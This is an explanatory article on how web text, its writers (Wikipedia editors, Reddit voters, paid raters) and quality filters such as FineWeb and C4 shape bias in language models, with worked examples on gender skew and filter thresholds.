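# How the quality and origin of internet text bias language models

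## How does text from the internet shape what a language model says?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text by calculating a probability for each word that could come next, given the words so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which developers train on trillions of words, most of them from the public web. The web is an unbalanced sample of human knowledge and opinion because some groups write far more of it than others, people tend to leave out what everyone already knows, and a growing share of pages now comes from language models. All of this affects the answers users get.

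*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the phrase "so long and thanks for" to illustrate how a language model predicts the next word. The model in the example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write a sentence, the model picks one of these words, adds it to the phrase and repeats the calculation. (Real models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words, but the process is the same.) A model answers questions the same way. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" the name "Charles" is a likely continuation, because training text contains many questions followed by their answers.

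The probabilities depend on the model's weights, adjustable numbers of which a large model has billions or trillions. Developers set them mainly in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The model goes through a very large corpus, or collection of text, and predicts each word in turn. After each wrong prediction, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the word in the text more probable. This procedure rewards matching the text, whether or not the text is true or fair. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can learn arithmetic from sentences like "The square root of 4 is 2". A model can learn to associate professors with men in the same way, if "he" follows "The professor said that" often enough.

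### From web crawl to assistant

Outsiders can rarely check what went into a corpus. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, the makers of proprietary models usually share only basics such as the size of the corpus, its main sources and the date when collection stopped. Anybody can download and run an open-weight model, but *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) notes that the makers of these models often don't disclose the exact data mixture, the filtering steps or the sources they rejected. A few projects publish everything, including Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process of building them.

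The team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They used simple rules to remove spam, adult content, pages that were too short or too repetitive, and everything that was not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies reduced this to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies left about 9.7 billion. The team then sorted the pages by topic and by the score of a quality classifier (a program that learns from examples to tell wanted pages from unwanted ones) and trained on 3.15 billion of them, about one in eighty of the original documents. In the final mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, 76.1% come from Common Crawl pages, 13.6% from academic PDFs, 6.9% from program code, and 0.04% from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks.

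The team then trained the model in a shorter stage on 100 billion tokens, chosen mainly to strengthen mathematics, coding and question answering. More than half of this text is synthetic, meaning that a language model wrote or rewrote it for training. The team produced some of it by having GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, turn Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions. A model can therefore train on the same web text both as people posted it and as another model rewrote it.

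The result at this point is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work with OpenAI's GPT models, in which a user asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old and the model replied with a similar request about the theory of gravity. Post-training fixes this by training the model first on example instructions with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked one as better, and finally on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Ettinger and colleagues followed the same order for the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step. Training the base model took more than 90% of their computing, so post-training is comparatively short and builds on patterns the model has already learned from the web.

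### Two routes of influence

Internet text can influence a model's answer through the weights, as described above, or through the prompt, which is the text the model is given as input.

What a language model learns from text stays in its weights when training ends. Zhong, in the university lecture *Retrieval Augmented Generation*, compares a model that relies only on its weights to a student who has memorised the library but may not open a book during the exam. This explains why a model can be out of date. Correcting it is hard because each association is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes, and changing one usually takes more training. Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, call correcting bias after the fact costly and insufficient. Their measurements suggest that it can also be imprecise. The base version of OLMo 7B, an earlier Allen Institute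 model, under-represented women in most occupations, while one of its post-trained versions over-represented them in most.

A model can also take in internet text through its prompt, which doesn't change its weights. Many assistants now use retrieval, in which software fetches documents, often through a web search, and adds them to the prompt so that the model generates an answer conditioned on them. A lecture from Stanford University (2026) gives the usual reasons for retrieval, including the need for information that no training corpus contains, such as last week's sports results and private company files. Jurafsky and Martin note that whatever the model picked up from the prompt is lost when the conversation ends.

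Suppose a false rumour about a medicine circulated on forums for years. If the model learned the rumour in training, the developer has to find out that the model repeats it, and then train the model further or build a new one. If the rumour came from a page that a search returned this morning, replacing that page can change the next answer. A bad page can also distort answers as soon as a search returns it, without any further training. The weights learned in training also determine how the model interprets the pages it receives.

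### A worked example: nurses

A small invented corpus shows how skewed text leads a language model to give skewed answers. It contains 1,000 sentences that begin "The nurse said that". The next word is "she" in 900 of them and "he" in the other 100, and nothing else in the sentences helps predict which it will be.

Let p be the probability that the model gives to "she", which leaves 1 − p for "he". The usual penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. It is close to zero for a confident hit and very large for a confident miss. Averaged over the corpus, the penalty is

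−0.9 × ln(p) − 0.1 × ln(1 − p).

This comes to 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.33 at p = 0.9, and 0.47 at p = 0.99. The minimum is at exactly p = 0.9, where the slope, −0.9/p + 0.1/(1 − p), is zero. A model that gave "she" a probability of 0.99 would gain a little on 900 sentences and lose far more on the other 100. The best predictor of this corpus therefore reproduces its proportions. It copies the corpus's skew, which is its systematic difference from a stated reference (here, an even split), without increasing it.

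The software still has to choose a word. If it samples at random according to the probabilities, about 900 of 1,000 new sentences about nurses will contain "she". The simplest alternative is greedy decoding, which *Text Generation* (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) defines as always using the most probable token. Greedy decoding produces "she" all 1,000 times, so the output no longer includes male nurses, even though the model's weights have not changed. Many systems take a middle course by using a setting called temperature to sharpen the probabilities before sampling. A temperature of 0.7 raises each probability to the power 1/0.7 and rescales the results, which turns 0.9 into about 0.96.

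Researchers call this second effect bias amplification. One measure of it, which *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) attributes to Zhao and colleagues, is based on the number of times a word occurs with one gender divided by the number of times it occurs with either. For "nurse" and women, this share is 0.9 in both the invented corpus and the sampled output but 1.0 in the greedy output, so only greedy decoding amplifies the bias. An audit that records only a model's top choice cannot distinguish copying from amplification. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) avoids this problem by using the output probabilities, because completing a sentence has no single right answer.

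*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 was more likely to follow 83% of 388 occupations with a male word than a female one, though nurse was among the exceptions. Thaler and colleagues could compare a model's output with its training text, because the corpus behind OLMo is public. In a sample from that corpus, only 28 of 220 occupations appeared more often with female terms than with male ones. They scored each occupation's distance from an even split, where 0 is even and 0.5 is all one gender. The average was 0.25 in the corpus sample and 0.35 in the base model's output, even though every setting they tried used sampling rather than greedy decoding. Some of that gap may come from the counting, since they discarded generated texts that mentioned both genders. Still, an ideal predictor would match the proportions in its training text, as in the nurse example,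 while a trained model can depart from them before anyone chooses how to pick words.

### Biased compared with what?

Bias here means a systematic difference between a model's behaviour and a stated reference. Whether a model that gives "she" a 90% probability is biased therefore depends on the reference, and people who argue about biased models often have different references in mind.

One reference for judging bias is the facts about the person. If a user asks about a particular nurse who is a man, "she" is an error, whatever most nurses are. Another is a population. Data USA's *Registered nurses* reports that women made up 87.8% of registered nurses in the United States in 2024, so the sampling system would be about two percentage points too high and the greedy system about twelve. The result depends on which population is used, and on whether the comparison is with what people do or with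 what they believe. The four models in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) made assumptions about men's and women's jobs that fitted popular perceptions better than official labour statistics. The third reference is a norm of fair treatment, for example that a letter of recommendation should not presume the nurse's sex, which a model can break in every letter even if it matches the labour statistics exactly.

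*FinGPT* (2023) tested a Finnish model by having it complete sentences of the form "The name of the [occupation] was", then used national records to help class the names as male or female. The gender split broadly matched that of Finland's actual labour force. The paper still treats the result as a reason not to apply such models naively to hiring decisions, where applicants should not be judged by the average for their profession.

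Models can also err in the opposite direction. In 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis, which met a norm of varied representation but got the history wrong. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) trace such cases to tests that treat every distinction between groups as unfair. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 assumed a model should treat all groups alike. A model can score well on such tests and still get facts about groups wrong, such as the fact that the American military draft applies only to men.

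Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, asked models about two applicants for one interview slot who had identical qualifications and differed only in race. When asked who was likely to be picked, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 named the white applicant and cited documented discrimination. When asked who should be picked, it chose the other applicant. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave both applicants an equal verdict each time, which is consistent with equal treatment but is a doubtful forecast, because audits keep finding discrimination in the labour market. Claude's answer does not settle what fairness requires either. The prompt told the model to select one person, and people who think identical applicants deserve identical treatment will object to any selection by race, while supporters of affirmative action may welcome this one. Bhargava and colleagues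 leave that dispute open, and their main score measures only how far a model separates the two questions.

### What "good" training text means

Quality, like bias, has to be judged relative to something. Developers clean a corpus hoping to keep text that is high-quality "under some notion of quality", as *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) puts it. The most useful definition is fitness for a purpose. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained many very small models on different mixtures of topics, tested each one, and calculated which mixture should score best. For web text, the calculated mixture had a much larger share of science and software pages. When they changed the tests to emphasize question answering, mathematics or coding, the calculated mixture changed too, so how useful a page about gardening or football is can depend on the tests chosen.

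"Quality" can refer to several separate properties of a corpus. A corpus is accurate if its statements are true, and clean if it is free of spam, duplicates, stray menus and garbled characters. It is diverse if it covers many subjects, styles and points of view. Diversity declines early in model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on model output first lose rare content and later decline in quality. A corpus is representative if it contains things in the same proportions as some population that the developer can name.

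A corpus can easily have one of these properties and lack another. A forum archive full of wrong medical advice may represent its members' beliefs very well. One page from each of a hundred dialects would be diverse but would represent almost no country's speakers. All 1,000 nurse sentences could be true and clean and still teach a model the wrong proportion for a hospital where half the nurses are men. Improving one property can also damage another. Jurafsky and Martin note that classifiers meant to remove abusive text often flag harmless writing in African American English, so filtering can make a corpus cleaner but less representative of the people who use the language.

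## Who writes the text that models learn from?

Members of the public write much of the text that language models learn from, their votes help decide which pages developers collect, and companies pay some of them to judge a model's answers during post-training. Wikipedia is the best place to study these writers because it keeps a public record of every edit.

### Wikipedia's editors

More than 15 million registered users have edited the English Wikipedia at least once, according to *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026), but far fewer keep editing. Across all languages, just over 600,000 account holders had made an edit in the previous 30 days, and about 270,000 of them (45%) worked on the English edition. *Princ-wiki-a Mathematica* (Eppstein, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) puts the number who made five or more edits a month in 2023 at 35,000 to 40,000, down from more than 60,000 in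 April 2007. The 2023 group is about a quarter of one percent of everyone who has ever edited, and it maintains more than 5 billion words.

Researchers often measure this kind of inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody contributes equally and close to 1 when one person contributes nearly everything. If nine editors make one edit each and a tenth makes 91, the coefficient is 0.81. *Early onset of structural inequality in the formation of collaborative knowledge, Wikipedia* (2016) calculated the coefficient for 863 projects of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia. The coefficient rose rapidly as the projects accumulated edits, which the paper attributes to open editing itself. *Global Patterns of Knowledge* (2025) studied more than 150 language editions of Wikipedia and found that a small group of editors dominated articles on science, cooking,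 conspiracy theories and controversies, even when edits by bots were excluded. On Twitter, the most active quarter of American adult users wrote 97% of all tweets by American adults, according to a 2021 report by Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation.

Unequal effort matters more because the busiest editors are not a random sample of the population. They are mostly men. *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (Wiki Education, 2025) reports that 80% of editors in the Wikimedia Foundation's 2024 survey identified as male, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse, though respondents could choose more than one option. Among editors in the United States, 3% were Black and 3.2% Hispanic, compared with 14.2% and 19.5% of the country's population.

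The share of editors who are men has changed little since 2008, when a large survey also put it at upwards of 80%, according to *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia. The 2018 survey, cited in *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025), gave 90%. Small changes in these figures mean little because editors choose whether to answer. In 2013, Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Shaw estimated the resulting bias in the 2008 survey, which had questioned readers as well as editors. Women made up 39.9% of its American readers but 49.0% in a representative Pew survey, so women seemed less inclined to respond. Assuming the same was true of editors, Hill and Shaw raised women's share of American editors from 17.8% to 22.7%, which still leaves a large male majority. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Community Insights 2026* describes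 a simpler sign-up for the survey planned for April 2026, and this may again change who answers.

Figures on where Wikipedia's editors live are older. The Oxford Internet Institute counted edits to all language editions in the last quarter of 2014 and found that 35.2% came from Europe, 23.6% from North America and 1.3% from Africa. The Netherlands produced more edits than all of Africa. On the English edition, nearly half of the editors are in the United States, and five countries that once belonged to the British Empire account for almost 75%, according to Denny Gallery's *Mapping Wikipedia*. India has the third most editors of the five. The Spanish edition is somewhat less concentrated. Spain and Argentina together had slightly over half of its very active editors, according to The Signpost (2019), a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers.

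The articles are skewed in similar directions. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (2026) compared the people listed in Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database of facts, with the world's population. It divided each group's share of the entries by its share of the population, so 1 means proportional coverage. The ratio was 0.57 for women, 5.50 for Western European and North American nationalities, 0.27 for nationalities of the Global South, and 0.07 for people born in rural places. More than 7% of the database's statements about which languages a person speaks or writes concern Czech, which about 0.15% of the world's population speaks. One active group of contributors, or one bulk import from a library catalogue, could explain this figure.

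Universities and parliaments excluded women for centuries, so fewer women had the careers that lead to an encyclopedia entry. Comparing people with similar achievements is therefore more informative than comparing Wikipedia's biographies with the world population. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* reviews research finding that women and people of colour are less likely to have an article than similarly notable white men, so history explains only part of the gap. Volunteers have also narrowed the gap. Wiki Education reports that women's share of English Wikipedia's biographies rose from under 16% to 20% in ten years, after editors organised to write more biographies of women.

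### Reddit's voters and the GPT models

Reddit is a collection of forums where users post links and comments and vote them up or down. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports that 26% of American adults used it in 2025, up from 18% in 2021. Adults under 30 were much more likely to use it than older adults. Men were more likely to use it than women, and Democrats more likely than Republicans. About four in ten college graduates used it, compared with 15% of people with no more than a high school diploma. The survey covered only Americans, and just under half of Reddit's daily users were in the United States at the end of 2024, according to the company's results. The survey also asked about use of any kind, so it doesn't show who posts or votes, and those people may differ from those who only read.

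Reddit users' votes helped select the training text for two early models from OpenAI. GPT-2, released in 2019, learned from a corpus called WebText, which contained about 8 million web pages. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) explains that OpenAI took pages that Reddit users had linked to before the end of 2017, provided the link had earned at least 3 karma, a score that goes up with upvotes and down with downvotes. Reddit users had not written most of these pages and did not know they were helping to choose training text. A handful of people in a small forum could give a link enough karma to qualify, while a page that nobody on Reddit had linked to was left out, however good it was. A second version, WebText2, added links from January to October 2018 and reached 20.3 million documents.

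GPT-3 followed in 2020, and its training mix gave an expanded version of this corpus far more weight than the corpus's size would suggest. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports the figures in the first two columns below. The figures in the other two are calculated from these by division.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of training mix | Share of all tokens | Mix share ÷ token share |
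|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 60% | 82.2% | 0.7 |
| WebText2 (pages linked on Reddit) | 19 | 22% | 3.8% | 5.8 |
| Books1 | 12 | 8% | 2.4% | 3.3 |
| Books2 | 55 | 8% | 11.0% | 0.7 |
| English Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 0.6% | 5.0 |

The five sources hold 499 billion tokens, of which WebText2 supplies 19 billion, or just under 4%. But WebText2 made up 22% of the training text, because OpenAI sampled the sources it considered better more often. On average, a WebText2 token was sampled almost eight times as often as a Common Crawl token. The paper's figures don't fully agree, since it also reports that GPT-3 went through WebText2 2.9 times in 300 billion tokens of training, which would put the share nearer 18%. Even at 18%, text that Reddit users had picked out made up almost five times as much of the training text as its size would suggest.

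### What developers disclose now

Few companies have published a table like that for a later model. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the official template includes a list of the web domains they scraped most heavily. The list does not show how often the model was trained on text from each domain, which was the important factor for GPT-3.

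The mixes used in open projects have changed a lot. One of the mixtures tested in *SlimPajama-DC* (2023), an experiment with openly available data, contained 3.8% Wikipedia and 3.3% Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on the answers. In Olmo 3, Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up only 0.04%, but that is still about 2.4 billion tokens, close to the 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia that OpenAI had for GPT-3. The amount of Wikipedia text in these corpora has stayed roughly the same while the rest of the training text has grown enormously.

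The public may still contribute as much as before. Most of Olmo 3's text comes from Common Crawl, which includes forums, blogs, product reviews and comment pages. The Common Crawl label records where developers found the text but not who wrote it, so nobody can calculate from these figures what share of a current model's training text comes from, say, American men under 30.

Reddit now charges AI companies for access to its users' posts. In February 2024, on the day it filed to go public, it announced a licence that gives Google access to new posts in real time for $60 million a year, according to CJR's *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025). A similar agreement with OpenAI followed a few months later, at an estimated $70 million a year. Reddit also blocked most unlicensed crawlers. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic, alleging that the company had kept scraping the site after claiming to have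 stopped. By August it had barred the Internet Archive from copying most of its pages, to prevent AI companies from getting the posts there.

As of October 2025, Reddit was preparing to renegotiate with Google. According to CJR, it proposed a price that rises as Reddit becomes more important to AI answers, and an arrangement that would steer Google's users towards posting on Reddit, which would produce more text for future training. In September 2025, Reddit had also backed Really Simple Licensing, a shared standard for setting licensing terms, though no major AI company had committed to it by then. Real-time access is useful for retrieval as well as training, and AI search tools cite Reddit heavily. A large company can pay for fresh posts, while a university group building an open corpus may have to use old copies. If that continues, models trained on open corpora, which are the best documented,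 will have the least access to recent forum discussion.

### Languages with few writers

A little over 40% of the pages in Common Crawl are in English, and about 0.2% are in Hindi, which hundreds of millions of people speak. Wikipedia has editions in 342 languages, but Seets and colleagues found that English accounted for 49% of page views over the past decade. Mandarin and Hindi, the second and third most spoken languages in the world, ranked eighth and twenty-fifth in page views. Mandarin ranked low partly because China has blocked Wikipedia on the mainland since 2019 and readers there have a domestic alternative, Baidu Baike.

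A Wikipedia edition can have many articles even if people have written few of them. At the start of 2025, the edition in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, had 6.1 million articles, more than any other edition except English and about twice as many as German. It has relatively few active users, and is so large because of Lsjbot, a program that the linguist Sverker Johansson built to generate articles in Cebuano and Swedish. A developer who relied on article counts would wrongly rank Cebuano among the best-documented languages.

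Small editions also depend heavily on non-native speakers. *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* (2020) warns that these contributors can crowd out local ones, and gives the Scots Wikipedia as an example. In 2020 it emerged that an American teenager who did not speak Scots had written thousands of its articles, largely by replacing English words one by one with Scots words from an online dictionary.

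Translation software has since made this much easier to do. Jacob Judah's 2025 article in MIT Technology Review, *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, describes how Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition and found that almost none of its articles came from people who spoke the language. Many were machine translations full of errors. Wehr eventually asked Wikipedia to close the edition, and its language committee agreed. Volunteers working on four African languages told Judah that between 40% and 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. These are estimates, and nobody has surveyed all the small editions in the same way. The damage is probably worst where Wikipedia is one of the few large sources of text in a language. A model then has little other text from which to learn that the sentences are wrong, and people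 may use that model to translate more articles.

### The people paid to judge answers

Post-training involves far fewer people. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, relied on about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that 19 of them answered. Of these respondents, about three quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Although OpenAI gave all the contractors the same written guidelines, they agreed with one another on about 73% of the comparisons. On the rest, which answer was ranked higher depended on who was judging.

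*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's opinion surveys. It compared the probabilities the models gave each answer with the responses of 60 groups of Americans. Base models came closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback had moved towards liberal, well-educated, wealthier and less religious people, and their range of answers had narrowed. One post-trained model put more than 99% of its probability on approving of President Biden, which is more unanimous than real groups of liberals.

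Raters with those opinions could have caused the shift, and the little that is known about the InstructGPT contractors' age and education is consistent with that explanation. The experiment cannot prove it, because OpenAI's guidelines and the example answers changed the model in the same stage of training, and nobody had asked the contractors Pew's questions. The models also date from 2022 or earlier, and developers now use other models for much of the rating.

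A more representative panel of raters may not be enough to fix this. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied considerably more than the responses of 21 leading models. Raters usually choose between a few model-generated answers. If those answers all express similar values, even a perfectly balanced group of raters cannot record a preference for something else.

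Some of the judgments and examples that companies buy from people also come from chatbots. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West paid 44 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the summaries came from a language model, using keystroke records, which show when somebody pastes in text, and a classifier trained to recognise ChatGPT's summaries. The sample was small, and chatbots are particularly good at summarising, so the rate for ranking two answers could be much lower. But Zhang, Xu and Alvero found a similar rate in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), where 34% of participants on a popular research platform said they used language models to answer open-ended questions. They also found that models' answers were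 more alike and more positive than answers people wrote before ChatGPT existed. A developer who pays for varied human opinions may therefore get a narrower set than the number of workers suggests.

### What crowds do well

Despite these skews, a corpus without text from the public would be much worse. Volunteers cover subjects that no publisher could afford to commission. Wiki Education calculates that the English Wikipedia would fill 3,624 printed volumes, compared with 32 for the last printed *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Wikipedia has around 27,000 articles on mathematics, and according to Eppstein and colleagues, many mathematicians look there first when they meet an unfamiliar idea. Forums add first-hand experience that reference works leave out, such as how it feels to come off a particular medicine or which part of a ten-year-old washing machine tends to break. Google pays $60 million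 a year for this material, which suggests that it is hard to get elsewhere.

Other users also correct mistakes, sometimes very fast. Within 24 hours of the London bombings on 7 July 2005, editors had changed the Wikipedia article about them 2,857 times, according to Seets and colleagues. Bots now make nearly 40% of all edits, including some that undo vandalism. *Global Patterns of Knowledge* found that in articles on science and cooking, other editors reversed the most active contributors' changes less often than those of occasional contributors. In articles on conspiracy theories and controversies, they reversed the most active contributors' changes more often, so a page on a disputed subject may reflect whichever side was more persistent.

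Correcting an error also requires a reader who knows the subject. *Can we cite Wikipedia?*, which generally defends the encyclopedia's reliability, reports that an article on an invented Aboriginal god, Jar'Edo Wens, stayed on the site for nine years, and one on an invented war in India for five. Few people looked at either article. The false Scots articles also lasted for years, in an edition with hardly any fluent editors, until a Reddit user who knew the language posted about them.

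## What do quality filters keep and throw away?

Filters remove most crawled text before a model is trained on it. They select pages mainly by form, vocabulary and style, because nobody can check billions of pages for truth. They can therefore remove a page for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

### From raw page to training text

FineWeb, an open corpus from the company Hugging Face, has one of the best-documented filtering pipelines. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) tested the pipeline's steps by training more than 70 small models that differed only in their training text.

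The team began with 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. Common Crawl supplies a text version of each page, but it is full of menus and boilerplate. The team instead extracted the text from the original HTML, which produced better models. They then removed addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, kept pages that a language classifier scored at 0.65 or more for English, and used simple rules to filter out repetitive text. This left about 36 trillion tokens.

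The next step was to remove near-copies. A method called MinHash turns the five-word sequences on each page into 112 numbers, arranged in 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers in any group match. If s is the share of the two pages' distinct five-word sequences that appear in both, the chance of a match is

1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴.

This is about 5% at s = 0.5, 77% at s = 0.75 and over 99.9% at s = 0.9, so the method detects close copies but rarely flags pages that only share some phrases.

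Removing more duplicates did not improve the data. When the FineWeb team removed duplicates across all the snapshots, starting with the newest, they lost up to 90% of the text in the oldest ones. In a snapshot from 2013, the remaining text was worse than the removed text, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. A plausible reason is that good pages stay online for years and appear in many snapshots, while junk disappears sooner. The team ended up removing duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens. A page that stays online can therefore appear in FineWeb many times, which gives it more weight in training.

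The team then applied rules of thumb. Some came from C4, an older corpus built from a 2019 crawl, such as dropping pages that contain a curly bracket (usually a sign of program code). The team rejected C4's rule of deleting every line without closing punctuation, because it removed around 30% of all tokens. They replaced it with a rule that drops pages where 12% of lines or fewer end in punctuation, and added one rule against repeated lines and another against pages where at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters. These three rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average test score by about 1%. They can also remove poems and lists of ingredients, however good. The finished corpus has 15 trillion tokens.

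### Scoring pages for quality

To build FineWeb-Edu, a stricter version of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages. Rating the whole corpus this way would have cost too much, so they trained a small classifier to imitate Llama's ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3.

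The filter kept only 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. A small model trained on FineWeb scored 33% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and 46% on ARC, a test of school science. The same model trained on an equal amount of FineWeb-Edu scored 37% and 57%. Developers still use the corpus, as in *EngGPT2* (2026).

Penedo and colleagues chose a threshold of 3, which they judged the best compromise between scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning and scores on other tests. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 2 would have kept 5.4 trillion tokens, about four times as many. The filter also shifted the mix of subjects towards education and history and away from business, entertainment and travel.

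Different definitions of quality select different pages. DCLM, another open corpus, was filtered with a classifier whose examples of good text included answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) applied the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers to one Common Crawl snapshot and listed the 1,000 web domains that supplied the most high-scoring pages for each. Only 368 domains were on both lists. In *SmolLM2* (2025), models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU and ARC, while models trained on DCLM did better on two tests of everyday reasoning, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA. The developers mixed the two corpora.

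Classifiers like DCLM's learn to tell a small set of good examples from ordinary web pages. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that an ideal classifier of this kind gives a page x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_good and p_web are the probabilities of finding such a page among the good examples and on the web. Suppose that one kind of page makes up 2% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web. It scores 2/2.1, or 0.95. Another kind makes up 10% of both and scores only 0.5, although it is five times as common among the good examples. A high score therefore means that a page is unlike the ordinary web as well as like the good examples.

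Nait Saada and colleagues trained models on increasingly strict selections of text and found that scores on a science test generally rose. But with most sets of good examples, the strictest selections made models worse at predicting the examples themselves, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. The benefit came from removing noise. Higher test scores after filtering are therefore weak evidence that the remaining pages resemble the good examples, and even weaker evidence that those pages are true.

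Newer filters are still strict. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) keeps the top 10% of documents and finds that a classifier trained only on English also works well for selecting text in other languages. *propella-1* (2026) warns that a single threshold may be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others, because the web differs between languages. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) scores factual accuracy separately from teaching style and keeps only pages above the median on accuracy and on two measures of teaching. This at least makes accuracy an explicit criterion, though a small language model assigns the scores.

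### Equal accuracy, unequal scores

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much style alone affects these scores. They told a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and roughly 6% to 7% of the pages moved from below the threshold to above it. Two other classifiers showed larger average increases. The figures are approximate because some rewrites may have altered the content.

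To illustrate what a gap of this size can do, suppose groups A and B each write 1,000 pages, and 90% of each group's pages are accurate. Group A writes like an encyclopedia and group B writes casually. The pages' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but the average is 2.0 for group A and 1.7 for group B.

| Threshold | Pages kept from A | Pages kept from B | B's share of kept pages |
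|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 500 | 382 | 43% |
| 3 | 159 | 97 | 38% |
| 4 | 23 | 11 | 32% |

At a threshold of 3, 16% of group A's pages pass the filter, compared with just under 10% of group B's. A stricter threshold widens the relative gap, because small differences in the average make large differences at the far end of a bell curve. If accuracy is unrelated to style, about 90% of the kept pages are accurate, the same as before filtering, and the filter has discarded about 1,570 accurate pages. On the real web, style does say something about accuracy, since spam is rarely well written. The stronger that connection is, the more a filter improves accuracy.

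### Whose pages the filters removed

One crude filter deletes every page that contains a forbidden word. The makers of the C4 corpus used a list compiled to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) compared C4 with a version made without the list and found that the list had removed 42% of pages classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% fell into groups of mostly sexual pages. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

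The dialect labels came from a program trained on tweets and census data, and they were often wrong. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) had native speakers of African American Language check C4 texts the program had picked out. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts the program was least sure of, but in only 23% of those it was most sure of. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names, so part of the 42% is probably search spam. But filtering with the word list lowered the frequency of every grammatical feature of the dialect that Deas and colleagues measured, which supports the original finding.

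Classifiers have subtler effects. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter OpenAI described for GPT-3, which learned to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages linked on Reddit from random web pages. They applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each difference was small when the others were held constant. For example, schools in areas with twice the home values scored one percentage point higher on average. The school characteristics together explained about 14% of the variation between schools.

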